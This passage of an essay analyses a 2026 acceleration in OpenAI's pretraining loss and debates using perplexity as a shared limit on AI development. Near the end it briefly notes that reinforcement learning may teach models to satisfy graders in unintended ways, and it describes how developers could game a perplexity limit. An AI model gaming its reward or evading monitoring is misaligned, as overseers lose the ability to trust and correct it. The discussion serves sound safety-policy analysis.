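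An independent evaluator could solve much of this by keeping its own private text and running every company's base models on it. Companies would have to trust the evaluator with those models, and might still object to publishing the results. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw confidential evidence inside the company, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's competitors now have a clearer picture of where it stands, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh this disadvantage.

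### Why the loss began to fall faster

Two days after OpenAI's post, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) published METR's analysis of the 13 models, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

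Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the newer rate and almost three years at the older rate.

The direction of the change is clearer than its size. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR now puts the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. A straight line describes the earlier "slow" period poorly because it averages a steep drop and a long plateau. The loss dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, but Mowshowitz points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

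The best objection to METR's analysis relies on that plateau. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of short posts on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the bend mostly reflects delayed gains. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research that had piled up, and used computing power that had been waiting for a successful run. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and thinks METR should have included it.

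Rough arithmetic supports gw. If OpenAI's loss had fallen steadily from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.80 in late 2026, it would have fallen by 0.04 to 0.05 a year. That is about twice the rate METR found for the slow period, but less than a third of the rate since February. If gw is right, the next few models should improve more slowly, because a backlog runs out.

Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks the difference may be partly because Anthropic's loss had already been declining, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. This fits the idea that delayed gains explain a large part of OpenAI's faster decline. But delayed gains at OpenAI can't explain any acceleration at Anthropic, so some of the acceleration may be common to both companies.

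### Could the bend be an artefact?

Several critics doubt the measurements. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The new tokenizer's vocabulary is about twice as large. If it split the test code into 5 percent fewer tokens, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would equal 0.96 per new token. GPT-4o's reported 0.904 would then be a real improvement on GPT-4, and part of the plateau would disappear. But this can't explain a fall that began in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

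Thirteen models are not many for fitting a line with two slopes and an adjustable break, which is probably why the estimates range from four to ten. OpenAI also admits that it has little held-out code. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, and Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out. Every model is scored on the same code, so an unusually easy or hard file affects them all, and chance alone seems unlikely to produce a fall of more than 0.1. A small set is a bigger problem if it happens to contain a lot of whatever recent models have trained on most.

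Ord also criticizes the test for consisting entirely of code, because newer models have trained on more code. A developer could lower this loss by replacing novels with programs in the training data, without making the model better at anything else.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Because the training data varied, they didn't think loss on a fixed text could compare the models fairly, so they used ten relatively easy benchmarks instead. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better models and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the same holds at OpenAI, most pretraining progress there comes from better data, which is the kind of progress that loss on a single fixed text measures least reliably.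 However, their experiments used at most 10^19 operations, a tiny fraction of what a leading model needs.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a LessWrong post from November 30, 2026, Ivanov measured the perplexity of 19 open models on code, web text and miscellaneous other text. The three sets of scores correlated strongly, and switching between them barely changed his main result. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's curve shows progress only on code. But none of the models were OpenAI's, so the shift towards code may still have made the bend steeper than it would be on ordinary prose.

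### Large gains at the same loss

Kaplan mainly complains that loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later training in which it learns to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Large-scale reinforcement learning made models far more capable but hardly changed their loss.

He compares loss with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. oaoage gives these values:

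| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though their losses were practically the same. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3 despite having a clearly lower loss.

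Loss is still useful despite the results in the table. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both lacked that training in long reasoning, and the one whose loss was 0.028 lower scored 10 points higher. If scores always rose with falling loss at that rate, o3's 22-point gain would have required a fall of about 0.06. By that estimate, reinforcement learning gave OpenAI a gain equivalent to most of the reduction in loss from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Two models are far too few to establish the rate, but the comparison gives some idea of how much progress the loss curve doesn't show.

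Pachocki accepts part of this. He notes that letting a model write out its reasoning doesn't lower its perplexity, although such reasoning is a large part of why o1 and o3 are better at hard problems.

The two measures also sped up at different times. Capability trends accelerated in 2024, around when reasoning models arrived, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. In early 2026 the loss began falling quickly, but neither Epoch's index nor METR's own showed a matching acceleration.

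METR researchers offered an explanation on December 5. As Techkoll describes it, models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, as well as in their base model's loss. A model that uses 10,000 reasoning tokens well can beat one that predicts text slightly better but gains little from thinking longer. OpenAI's improvements may have come mainly from better use of tokens in 2024 and 2025 and more from better prediction in 2026. Models can use many tokens on the capability indexes, so the indexes would reflect both kinds of progress and could rise steadily throughout. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note, which gets less review than its reports.

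One result from Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits this explanation. Epoch found no acceleration, only a single linear trend, on WeirdML V2, a set of machine learning tasks in which a model gets just five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Models have less opportunity to benefit from long trial and error on this test, though Epoch also notes that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on this kind of task.

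*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, observes that the 2024 acceleration in Epoch's index was really an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's trend roughly doubled in slope only in late 2025. Many people credit coding agents with speeding up Anthropic's research, but nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning simply reached Anthropic later. If so, a mostly one-time gain from a new stage of training can look like a change in the pace of research. gw makes much the same argument about OpenAI's jump in pretraining.

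### Perplexity as a speed limit

Pachocki wants companies to adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. A company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone. If the limit were a loss of 0.70, a company with a model at 0.71 could keep using and studying it, but could not train a model with a loss below 0.70 until it had shown, for example, that its monitoring reliably caught attempts at deception.

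Mowshowitz collects several favourable reactions. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits around. Another commenter preferred it to a limit on computing power because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A limit on compute would not capture these gains, but loss falls when they make a base model better at prediction.

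Kaplan also considers loss an excellent research tool because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most obvious is that a model could stay below the limit and still become much more capable through reinforcement learning, as GPT-4o's successors did.

Another drawback is that developers can change a model's measured perplexity by changing how they train the model or format the test. Under a limit on perplexity, a developer would want its model to look worse than it is, whereas the usual worry with benchmarks is that a developer will make its model look better. Keeping the test set private would not prevent this.

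Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. More subtly, a developer could take a tenth of the model's probability at every step and spread it evenly over the whole vocabulary. The model's top choice would never change, but its loss would rise by about 0.1, so a model at 0.76 would appear to be at about 0.86, close to GPT-4.5. An inspector with access to the probabilities could easily spot this. It would be harder to object if the developer moved most of its code data from pretraining to a later stage, which would raise the base model's loss on code but leave the finished product much the same.

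Kaplan also worries that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so the model may learn to satisfy the grader in ways its developers didn't intend. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to a related problem in Anthropic's reply: a company waiting at the limit could spend the time finding better ways to train, then might apply them all at once when it met the milestone. OpenAI's curve may show what that looks like, if gw is right that two years of research arrived together in early 2026.

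### How much progress a limit would leave

Ivanov tried to measure how fast models improve at a fixed perplexity, using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He included every reasoning model with a known base model and a score on Epoch's index, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for his machine. This left 19 models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026.

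He measured each base model's log-perplexity on nine datasets, all written after the models' training data ended, and adjusted for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted this equation:

capability index = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The constant c is the yearly improvement among models whose base models predict text equally well. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The equation explained 90 percent of the variation in scores. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Ivanov's estimate is 52 percent of that rate, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent.

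So if open-weight developers had been unable to lower their perplexity but had otherwise worked as they did, progress would have continued at about half speed. Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the pace of progress. He is not sure the trend would hold under an actual limit, which would leave later training and longer reasoning as the only practical ways to improve a model. Companies would probably put more people and computing power into both, so progress could well be faster than half speed.

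Simple changes to the method had little effect on the result. Looking only at models from a single developer changed it more, though 52 percent stayed within the margin of error. The sample is small, with nineteen models from overlapping groups of developers, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

Kaplan's pairs suggest that closed models can improve faster than Ivanov's estimate of 6.9 points a year. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet came out eight months apart and differ by 10 points at nearly equal loss, a rate of 15 points a year. GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points in less than a year. Both rates are at least twice Ivanov's, assuming the two versions of the index have similar scales. But these pairs span the introduction of reasoning models, which could happen only once, while every model in Ivanov's sample already had reasoning training. Kaplan also chose these examples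 to make a point. Ivanov's estimate is probably the better guide to steady progress, while Kaplan's pairs are more useful for judging what a new training method can do.

The 52 percent figure might also be too high. Some open-weight developers train on the output of stronger closed models, so they would have less to learn from if a limit held back the closed models too.

### Where the two companies agree

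OpenAI and Anthropic disagree less than the title of Lorica's article suggests, since neither proposes a single speed limit. Pachocki's common limits would draw on measurements besides loss. Kaplan also wants to work on shared measures, and published Anthropic's curve to respond in kind. Both accept that loss tracks the quality of pretraining, and want further progress to depend on how well people can understand and monitor the models.

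OpenAI and Anthropic differ over how central loss should be. Anthropic plans to track a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others. In September it had already proposed some measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of research done by AI, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of computing power. These relate more directly to what Kaplan most wants to prevent, AI improving itself without human oversight, but they are harder to define than an average over tokens. Anthropic's figures also depend on its own records, just as OpenAI's loss depends on its own code.

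A company could use any of these measures to decide when to stop, but deciding when it may start again requires a test of whether people understand the model well enough. According to oaoage, Kaplan concedes that there is no solid science of alignment yet.
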